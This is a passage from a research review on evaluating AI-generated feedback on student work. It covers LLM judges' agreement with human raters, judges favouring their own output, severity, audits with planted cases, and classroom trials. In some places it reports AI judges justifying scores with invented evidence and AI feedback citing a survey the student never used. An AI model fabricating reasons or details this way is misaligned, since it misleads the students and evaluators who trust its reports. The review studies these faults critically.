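| OpenAI o1 | 8.50 | 61 |
| Assistant 1 | 8.23 | 22 |
| Assistant 2 | 8.10 | 29 |
| Assistant 5 | 8.00 | 21 |
| Assistant 8 | 7.80 | 83 |
| Assistant 3 | 7.77 | 20 |
| Assistant 6 | 7.03 | 22 |
| Assistant 9 | 5.97 | 18 |

The model outscored seven of the nine assistants and was more consistent, with 79% of its messages scoring 8 or more, against 62% of theirs. But it also wrote two to three times as many words as most of them. Length didn't guarantee a high rating, since the assistant who wrote the most came seventh. The best assistant wrote about as much as the model and scored more than a point higher. That assistant was also a co-instructor on the course, and the others' only training was written guidelines, so the ranking is weak evidence of what trained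 assistants could do.

The team then had o1 score the same 360 messages. Its prompt contained the full rubric, the code, example correct answers, the student's answer and the feedback, and it returned five numbers. The table shows the range of weighted kappas across pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two people | A person and the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging what is right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
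| Identifying issues | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Giving guidance | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Concealing the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversational language | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

The judge agreed least with people on identifying issues, which depends most on reading the student's answer correctly. Some of the difference may come from practice, because the people had three rounds of calibration and the judge had only the written rubric.

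The judge, o1, also favoured its own feedback. The human raters had scored o1's messages 0.59 points above the average assistant's, and the judge widened that gap by scoring o1's messages higher than the raters did and the assistants' lower. Both differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues chart the size of the bias but don't give a number. Because the experiment used only one judge, it can't distinguish a preference for o1's own writing from a preference for AI writing in general.

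Self-preference does not explain all of the judge's errors either. People rated Assistant 6, whose comments dealt only with what needed fixing, 2.6 points below Assistant 7, but the judge rated the two about equal. It also preferred Assistant 6 to Assistant 4, whom people had ranked second of the ten authors.

### Measuring self-preference

A model that ranks its own feedback first may be right, so a measure of self-preference has to allow for quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, do this by having several judges rank the same answer:

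self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the difference is 2. All the judges rank the same text, so the answer's quality cancels out.

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the sources hidden. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This bias appeared with or without a rubric, and revealing which model wrote each answer weakened it only slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

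The effect can be smaller on other tasks. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that three leading models were only modestly more lenient towards responses from their own family, in a regression that adjusted for how strict each judge is and how often each model's responses fail. No comparable figure exists for recent models judging feedback on student work.

### Why a judge from another family may not help

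Having one company's model judge another's may not remove the bias towards AI feedback. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Judges tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, meaning that they assign its words higher probabilities. Models trained on similar data predict each other's writing well, so a judge from another family can still prefer AI feedback to a teacher's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves.

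A second model can check a judge model's verdicts, with limited success. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a checker from the same family as the judge recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one option. Checkers from other families could do better, but which one worked best depended on the type of cue.

Ansari and colleagues' formula can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If all eight judges moved long answers up two places, the rank from an answer's own model and the ranks from the others would shift together, and the result wouldn't change. A panel drawn from several model families can average out preferences that differ between its members, but not a shared preference for length. Finding such a bias requires human scores or test cases with a known answer.

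### Severity and halo in newer judges

AI judges, like human examiners, differ in severity, which is how harshly they score work of the same quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the severity of 12 AI judges on 977 Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.53, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

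An average feedback score of 4.2 out of 5 may reflect the judge more than the feedback. Updating the judge can also change scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the same essays' scores by 133 points, so a school that switched judges between two terms could mistake the update for a decline in quality.

Researchers can correct for an AI judge's severity by having it score a sample that people have already scored. Sunkavalli tested this on one harsh judge with a pass mark of 600. Without correction, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from the judge. After the judge's scores were adjusted using 100 human-scored essays, that share fell to 10%, but the share of essays wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the constant difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, but not the judge's errors on particular essays.

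The evidence on halo, where scores for separate criteria influence each other, is less clear. A first comparison suggested that AI judges show at least as much halo as human raters. But when both scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, so this is a sensible precaution for feedback rubrics too.

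### Choosing the revision that fixed less

Newer judges can also overlook whether a text solves the problem it was meant to solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good AI answers, such as the wrong programming library. A model revised each answer twice, once with a comment explaining the error and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked the better revision or declared a tie.

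For the real complaints, one of the revising models fixed the problem 89% of the time with the user's comment and 70% without it. The judge nevertheless preferred the revisions written without the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked only at cases where the model fixed the problem with the comment but not without it. The judge chose the fixed version in 34% of these cases for the stronger revising model and 54% for the weaker one. For planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%.

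The figures for planted errors are more reliable. Another AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Ties also counted as wrong, so 34% doesn't mean the judge being evaluated chose the worse revision in the other 66%.

Part of the explanation seems to be that judges struggle with errors they couldn't have found themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged another model's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided and 72.2% on those it could fix only with the comment. Koutcheme and colleagues had expected this, since a judge can't confirm that feedback covers every fault in a program unless it can find those faults. Revisions written without the comment also contained more changes of style, which the judge tended to reward. Giving the judge a teacher's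 list of the work's faults would address its difficulty in finding errors, but not its tendency to reward changes of style.

### Whether judges reproduce learners' evaluations

Some developers hope AI judges can stand in for students. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 321 Japanese high school students who had rated AI feedback on their biology answers. The students rated six qualities, including clarity and trustworthiness. The feedback came in six styles, such as encouraging, comprehensive or focused on keywords.

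The researchers first averaged the ratings for each combination of style and quality. The rank correlation with the students' averages was 0.64 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for the smallest model. These correlations are based on only 36 averages, so even 0.64 doesn't show that a model can predict which of two messages in the same style students will prefer. For individual students' ratings, the correlation was around 0.1 for many models. It rose to at most 0.48 when the researchers gave a model the same student's ratings of feedback on six other questions.

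The AI judges erred mostly by overrating detailed feedback. In 65 cases, GPT-5's average rating was at least one point higher than the students' on the three-point scale, and it was never that much lower. The feedback was in the comprehensive style in 29 of these cases. Some models also justified their ratings with invented evidence, such as agreement with "the teacher's explanation" when the prompt contained no such explanation. A judge's stated reasons therefore need to be checked against the work, just as the feedback does.

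### Auditing a judge with planted cases

A researcher can test a judge before relying on it by planting cases that have a known right answer. Four kinds cover the main risks, and the researcher can make all of them from Message C:

| Planted case | Change to Message C | What the grounding score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but irrelevant | Replace the advice with a polished paragraph on the history of school timetables | Fall |
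| Wrong but plausible | State that the student answers the parents by saying *grades* matter more | Fall |
| Padded | Add a summary of the student's own argument | Stay the same |
| Swapped | Attach the message to the argument for keeping the 8:00 start | Fall |

The padded case shows whether a judge rewards length. It also provides a baseline for the other cases, since the researcher can subtract the share of scores that fall after harmless padding from the share that fall after planted errors. The medical study of planted errors found that a control should resemble the error as closely as possible, so the set should also include cases with accurate details in place of the wrong ones.

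The judge must not know what the researchers changed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges see the question, the answer and the original sources, but aren't told what false value the researchers introduced. To get full credit, they have to name the wrong claim and the source passage that bears on it.

Some AI judges fail badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 493 generated pairs of responses, with one response in each pair meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. A small Qwen model changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when they were paired with unrelated questions.

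A good result can also be misleading. The Gemini judge that often missed the better revision preferred the original answer to the version with a planted error 96.6% to 99.4% of the time. Those two texts were identical except for the error, which makes it stand out in a side-by-side comparison. In practice, judges compare messages that differ in wording, length and tone. An audit should therefore also have the judge score each version in a separate call, and include pairs in which the accurate message is plain and the faulty one is polished.

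The judge's instructions need testing as well. *MAWILE* (2026) describes audits that reword the prompt but keep its meaning, so the verdicts should stay the same. When Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient changed considerably.

### When consistency helps

Defenders of AI judges reply, with good evidence, that people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), agreement among three AI judges scoring Thai bar exam essays was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.36 among human examiners. Without the model answer, the AI judges' agreement fell to 0.47, still higher than the examiners'. Sunkavalli's audit used more than 110,000 calls, far more scores than any group of examiners could provide.

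Consistency in an AI judge helps when the main problem is random error, or when a researcher uses the same version of the judge to compare two feedback systems. If the judge scores both systems too low by the same amount, the difference between their scores doesn't change. Consistency also helps with monitoring, because a change in a stable judge's scores is more likely to reflect a change in the feedback.

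Scoring more messages doesn't help when the judge's error favours one system. If a judge rewards detail, a larger sample only makes the more detailed system's undeserved lead look more certain. Adding human raters who share a bias has the same effect. Sunkavalli found the same limit with repeated scoring, which made a judge's scores more stable but, on most essay sets, left them less accurate than a second trained rater's.

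*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an evaluator in an educational product that runs one judge on the same rubric several times to reduce false alarms. Repetition can remove false alarms that appear only in some runs, but not those the model raises every time. The developers didn't check the results against human labels, which could have revealed the false alarms that remained.

Persistent errors do the most harm when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers according to a judge's complaints. When the judge couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after one round, and fell again with further rounds. Telling the models to revise without giving them any complaints raised it to 87%. A tool that rewrites feedback until an AI reviewer approves it could do similar damage if the reviewer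 doesn't see the student's work.

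## What recipients' ratings and later improvement show

People can find a text accurate and personal even when its author knew nothing about them. This limits what recipients' ratings of feedback can show, even though recipients know their own work better than any rater or AI judge. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality sketch and told them it was based on their individual results. They had all received the same sketch, yet they rated it as describing them very accurately. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the personal validation effect.

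Message A, which calls the argument for a 9:00 start wonderful, could benefit from the same effect. Its sentence "You let your passion for the topic shine through" sounds personal and is pleasant to read, but it would suit almost any student's argument.

### Favourable predictions that nobody had personalised

In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) tested the effect with AI. The 238 participants gave their date and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Lee told them that astrology, personality analysis and an AI system would each use this information to predict how they would invest.

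The research team had written the predictions in advance. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that they were likely to invest rationally and earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. Participants rated the favourable predictions 36% more valid, 42% more personalised, 27% more reliable and 22% more useful than the unfavourable ones.

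The largest difference was in ratings of personalisation, although neither version used any information about the reader. Asking students how well feedback fits their essay may therefore partly measure how much they like the verdict. Authors also give lower ratings to reviews that reject their papers, which is consistent with this. But the favourable predictions may also have been true of more people, since many participants probably did invest sensibly. The experiment included no truly personalised prediction, so it can't show whether people would have distinguished one from a generic prediction.

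Recipients can check much of the feedback on their work immediately, which they can't do with a prediction. The student who receives Message B needs no expertise to reject its claim that they cited a survey of 200 students, because they know they didn't. Judgements are harder to check, and the student may have no idea whether the argument really is "well organised". Omissions from the feedback are harder still, because a student who could see the weak step from the later start to the better grades might well have fixed it before submitting the argument.

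### A semester of student appraisals

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* followed recipients much longer than most studies do. In autumn 2025, 283 first-year humanities students in Estonia wrote short reflective essays on 13 lectures. For each essay, they pasted a shared prompt into a chatbot of their choice, then wrote one or two sentences on whether the feedback was substantive and useful or had mistakes or other problems.

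GPT-5.4 sorted the 2,988 appraisals by attitude and main theme. By its classification, recipients found the feedback helpful in 57% of appraisals, had mixed views in 34% and found it unhelpful in 9%. The most common theme was usable advice or a clear next step, which accounted for 53% overall but fell from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth assignment.

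These figures don't measure how often the feedback was wrong. Each appraisal received only one theme, so if a student mentioned both a useful suggestion and a misreading, only one was counted. Students also can't report misreadings they didn't notice. Two researchers checked the coding on only 25 appraisals, and GPT-5.4's theme matched at least one researcher's in 96% of them. Matching either one is a lenient test, because the researchers agreed with each other on only 76%.

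Some recipients may not have written the essays they submitted, and a student who has barely read their own essay is less able to notice when feedback misdescribes it. An AI-text detector classified 28% of the essays as likely AI-generated and another 12% as mixed. The likely AI-generated share rose from 8.5% on the first assignment to 40.3% on the last. The detector doesn't officially support Estonian, although it made no errors on 25 human-written and 25 fully AI-generated test texts.

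#### What the revised prompt changed

After the fourth assignment, the teachers revised the chatbot's prompt. They removed the instruction to begin with something positive if possible, even when the essay was deficient. They told the chatbot to name any problem explicitly and to explain briefly how to reflect more deeply, instead of giving advice to "just be deeper".

The share of feedback with the top specificity score, 5, rose from 2% to 11%, and the share scoring 3 or less fell from 2% to under 1%. The paper concludes that the change mainly reduced complaints about generic or repetitive feedback, but its statistical model complicates that conclusion. Each extra point of specificity was associated with about 40% lower odds of such a complaint, but at the same specificity and point in the semester, the odds were about 2.4 times as high under the new prompt as under the old one.

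The new prompt raised average specificity by only about 0.04 points in a related model, far too little to offset that difference. Everyone switched prompts at the same time, so the extra complaints could also reflect students' growing boredom with the feedback. These results don't show that the new prompt reduced complaints.

The specificity scores also varied too little to reveal much about quality. About 91% of the messages scored 4 and 8% scored 5, so two messages picked at random would have the same score about 83% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also instructed not to judge correctness, so a message could refer to the essay throughout, misread it, and still score 5.

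Students who thought they had been misread probably often still rated the message 4 or 5. An average assignment had about 230 appraisals, so a 19% complaint rate would mean roughly 44 complaints of misreading on the twelfth assignment alone, yet fewer than 30 messages scored below 4 in the whole semester. Students also did not reliably rate more specific feedback as more helpful.

Students who found the feedback helpful didn't write a deeper reflection next time either. This was a weak test, because 94% of the essays fell into the same depth category and the course didn't require students to revise anything.

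### Perceived usefulness and measured improvement

Randomised trials allow a better comparison between what students think of feedback and what they do with it. Chen and colleagues summarise several. In a 2024 trial by Meyer and colleagues, 459 German tenth-graders learning English wrote an argumentative essay. One group received feedback from GPT-3.5 and revised it, while the other received only a general instruction to revise. Both groups then wrote an essay on a new topic.

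The trial reported its effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, *d* also gives the chance that a random student from the feedback group has a higher score than a random student from the other group:

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Chance that the student with AI feedback scores higher |
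|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 1.19 | 80% |
| Motivation for future writing | 0.36 | 60% |
| Positive emotions | 0.34 | 59% |
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 | 55% |
| Quality of the essay on a new topic | 0.13 (not significant) | 54% |

The effect on perceived usefulness was about six times the effect on the revision. Part of that gap comes from the comparison, because almost any comment seems more useful than being told to revise. The effects in the last two rows are close, so the trial doesn't establish that feedback helped with the revision but not with the new essay. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the gap between the first row and the others is still a reason not to measure improvement by satisfaction.

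Programming students gave similarly favourable ratings in a 2025 trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, which Chen and colleagues also describe. Some of the 248 students received GPT-4o explanations of their compiler errors, and 81% of this group rated the explanations very or extremely useful. On a later test without AI help, the group's scores did not differ significantly from the other students' scores, but the group finished faster, in 27 minutes on average compared with 33. Their ratings may therefore have reflected a benefit that did not show in their test scores.

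Help can also raise performance only while students have it. In another trial that Chen and colleagues summarise, Zhou and colleagues gave 129 programming students AI explanations of errors for the first half of each module and withdrew them for the second. The students did better than a comparison group while they had the explanations, but almost all of the advantage then disappeared, which a study that measured only the first half would have missed.

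#### Tailored feedback against one text for everyone

Most trials compare AI feedback with no feedback, so they can't show whether grounding matters. Kinder and colleagues came closer to testing this in a 2025 trial with 269 trainee teachers, which Chen and colleagues also describe. The trainees judged a fictitious teacher's recommendation and explained their reasoning. Half received feedback that GPT-4 had written on their answer. The others all received the same expert text, which gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it.

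On a new case, trainees who received tailored feedback justified their decisions slightly better but did not make more accurate ones. They also found the feedback more useful and wrote longer answers. The effect on length was ten times the effect on the quality of the justifications (an *f*² of 0.170 against 0.017). The raters didn't know which feedback each trainee had received, but they could see how much each had written, and longer answers can get higher scores. The two kinds of feedback also had different authors, so the small gain may not be due to tailoring alone.

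### Better revisions in the FeedbackWriter trial

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* made a stronger comparison in an introductory economics course with 354 students. Eleven teaching assistants used a tool called FeedbackWriter to comment on first drafts. For each rubric item, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the draft met the requirement, and suggested a comment. The teaching assistants could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions, so they checked any AI feedback before students received it.

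The researchers randomly chose which assistants and their classes would use the AI suggestions on the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. The assistants without the suggestions had the same rubrics and a collection of comments from previous years.

Students whose assistants had AI suggestions improved their drafts by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the others. Adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences reduced the advantage to about 5 points, an effect size of 0.50. This effect is much larger than the effect on revision in Meyer and colleagues' trial, even though the comparison group in this study received comments from trained people.

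But the extra improvement doesn't show that the comments were better grounded. With AI suggestions, the feedback averaged 286 words instead of 157 and covered more of the rubric. Students may have fixed more because the feedback pointed out more. The added length was part of the help students received in this trial, so a school choosing a tool would have little reason to adjust for it. A researcher studying grounding would need to separate its effect from that of length.

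#### The same model suggested changes and scored them

The same GPT-4o procedure that judged the drafts and suggested comments also produced the scores for both drafts. If its interpretation of a requirement was wrong, its suggestions could lead students to follow that interpretation, and their scores would then rise for doing so. The assistants corrected about one in nine of its judgements, which would have kept some of these mistakes from reaching students.

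To check the scoring, a human expert judged 60 essays on 35 requirements each. The procedure's judgements matched the expert's in 84.6% of the 2,100 cases. That is reassuring about the scores in general, but an overall figure can't show whether errors were equally common in both groups. If the procedure scored revisions made in response to its own suggestions even slightly too high, that could account for much of a 5-point advantage. A better check would be to have a person score a sample of revisions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

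#### No difference on the test

People scored the follow-up test without knowing who was in which group, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. The average was 59% with AI suggestions and 56% without, but the group without suggestions had more results from the second test, on which scores were much lower. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points.

The statistical model for the test also adjusted for the quality of the final draft. This could hide a benefit, because better feedback might help students learn by helping them write a better draft. Any such benefit was probably tiny, since in the published estimates a final draft that was 5 points better went with a test score less than half a point higher. The paper suggests that revising gave students too little practice with each concept, which is plausible when many requirements come up only once.

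### Popular feedback that led to fewer correct answers

The kind of feedback that recipients rate highest can also differ from the kind that produces the best results. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) gave 321 Japanese high school students seven multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 had written six versions of the feedback for every possible answer, and the system chose one version at random for each question. Students rated the feedback and, if their answer was wrong, tried the question again.

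| Version | Correct on the second try | Odds of agreeing that it showed what to review, relative to the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Key terms highlighted | 58.2% | 1.18 |
| Every step of the reasoning covered | 52.9% | 1.20 |
| Knowledge beyond the question | 52.1% | 0.62 |
| Praise and encouragement | 48.6% | 0.86 |
| Concrete steps and checklists | 46.9% | 1.07 |

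Students liked the concrete steps about as much as the plain explanation, but were 17 percentage points less likely to answer correctly after reading the steps. Those steps would score well for being actionable under many rubrics, including some that assess only the feedback's text. In this task, a direct explanation of the error seems to have helped more than instructions on how to find it. The steps might still teach a better way of working, which an immediate second try wouldn't reveal.

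Students were less likely to call the praise-heavy feedback trustworthy than the plain version (odds ratio 0.58), contrary to what the Barnum effect might suggest. This may be because 20 of the 37 praise-heavy messages gave no concrete indication of what to revise. These students knew that their answer was wrong, so they had a reason to want more than encouragement. Praise may more easily satisfy essay writers, who have no right answer to look for.

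Feedback that gives away the answer could also have distorted the study's measure of improvement, because recipients can then make perfect corrections without learning anything. Furuhashi and colleagues found that 29 of the 222 messages indirectly revealed the answer, and excluded the responses to them. The plain version ranked first with or without those responses.

### Students who never act on the feedback

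Good advice can't improve a draft if the student doesn't use it. At the University of Queensland, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, studied 13,037 students who wrote practice questions and other study materials for their classmates. The university's platform offered AI help in a different way each semester:

| Semester | AI help before submission | Estimated share edited afterwards | Average peer rating (out of 5) |
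|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | Comments to read | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| Second, 2025 | Optional chat, with no automatic comments | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| First, 2026 | Comments, with a prompt to choose suggestions and discuss them | 26.2% | 4.33 |

Even with the most successful version, students left about three-quarters of the materials unchanged after receiving comments. Judging each comment by whether the material improved would have made most of the sound comments look worthless.

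Prompting students to choose a suggestion may well make them more likely to act, but the study overstates its evidence for this. In the first semester, an edit counted only if it came immediately after the comments, whereas in the third, any later edit counted. Neither measure shows whether the student followed a suggestion or changed something else. The platform also moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini for the third semester, so better comments could explain some of the increase.

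Peer ratings rose in the second semester, when almost nobody used the AI help, and again in the third. Students may have been getting better help elsewhere, or later groups may have rated each other more generously. Students were not randomly assigned to the three versions, so the rise from 4.19 to 4.33 is weak evidence that acting on the feedback improved the work.

### Authors' replies as a check on reviews

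Scientific authors often say publicly whether they accept a reviewer's comment and what they will do about it. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used such replies from about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate comments and recorded whether the authors agreed with each one and whether they promised to act on it, now or in future work.

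Author replies are especially useful for measuring grounding when they point to material already in the paper, which the reviewer may have missed. Anyone can check the paper for that material without deciding whether the author's overall opinion of the review is fair.

Mun and colleagues trained a small model on comments that authors had accepted and promised to act on, then refined it with examples of better and worse feedback. Thirteen authors judged comments that three models wrote about their papers, and these judgments did not affect their chances of publication. They considered 58.1% of the trained model's comments valid, compared with 41.5% for the same model before training and 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, a larger Google model.

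The trained model still seems to misread papers. In the original ICLR discussions, authors pointed to existing material in reply to about 3% of human reviewers' comments. Among the AI comments, the highest rates were 8.1% where authors accepted the comment and 24.2% where they rejected it. These percentages match 5 and 15 out of 62 comments, and only the trained model had 62, so about a third of its comments seem to have raised something the paper already dealt with.

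That comparison probably makes human reviewers look somewhat better than they are. Authors replying at ICLR want the reviewer to recommend their paper, so they have a reason to agree politely and promise a change. The 13 authors had no such reason. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that replies also depend on time pressure and the customs of the field.

Training a model on whether authors accept comments can also favour generic ones. After this training, one version of the model wrote more comments that went beyond the human reviewers' shared criticisms and that authors would probably accept and act on. But the gain was concentrated in requests for experiments on more datasets, which authors can easily accept even when they are generic.

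### How a better draft can mislead

A draft can improve after feedback that isn't specific to it. Message A's advice to add more evidence is generic, but the argument for a 9:00 start does have too little evidence. A student who follows the advice and finds a good study of teenagers' sleep will hand in a better argument. The improvement shows that the advice was useful for this draft, but it doesn't make Message A specific.

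False feedback can have the same effect. Message B asks the student to explain who ran the survey. An honest student will ignore this, but one anxious to please might describe an invented survey of 200 students. A scorer who sees only the new draft could then give it extra credit for evidence. The scorer would catch the invention by checking whether the draft's claims are true, but not by scoring its structure and detail.

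Accurate feedback doesn't always lead to a better draft either. To follow Message C, a student must explain why the later start caused the better grades, which requires evidence the student may not have. Another student might delete the example, which removes the error but leaves the argument with less support.

Researchers can extend the shuffling test to measure how much of the improvement depends on grounding. They would randomly give students feedback on either their own draft or a classmate's draft for the same assignment, with names and obvious mismatches removed. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would have come from general advice or the extra time spent revising. In a real course, the second group should receive feedback on their own drafts before their work is graded.

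### What each source of evidence can reveal about grounding

Recipients, raters and revisions are each good at exposing different faults:

| Fault | Recipient | Rater who has the work | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Easy to notice for someone who wrote the work | Found by checking the statement | Can go unnoticed, or even lead to a higher score |
| Generic comment | May seem personal, especially if it is kind | Found by comparing it with other work | May still help a weak draft |
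| Missed major fault | Hard to notice | Found with a list of the work's faults | The fault often remains |
| False fault | Depends on the recipient's knowledge | Found by someone who knows the subject | Correct work may get worse |
| Excess praise | May be welcome | Found by comparing it with a standard | Hard to separate from other reasons for not revising |
| Advice the student can't follow | The best witness | Has to guess | Little changes, but the reason is unclear |

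Recipients' answers are most useful for judging whether feedback is grounded when the questions are about the work. A student asked "How useful was this feedback?" can answer with an overall impression. If asked "Does it mention anything that isn't in your essay?", the student who received Message B could report the survey, and another person could confirm the answer by reading five sentences. Asking before students see their grade would also keep disappointment with the grade from affecting their answers.
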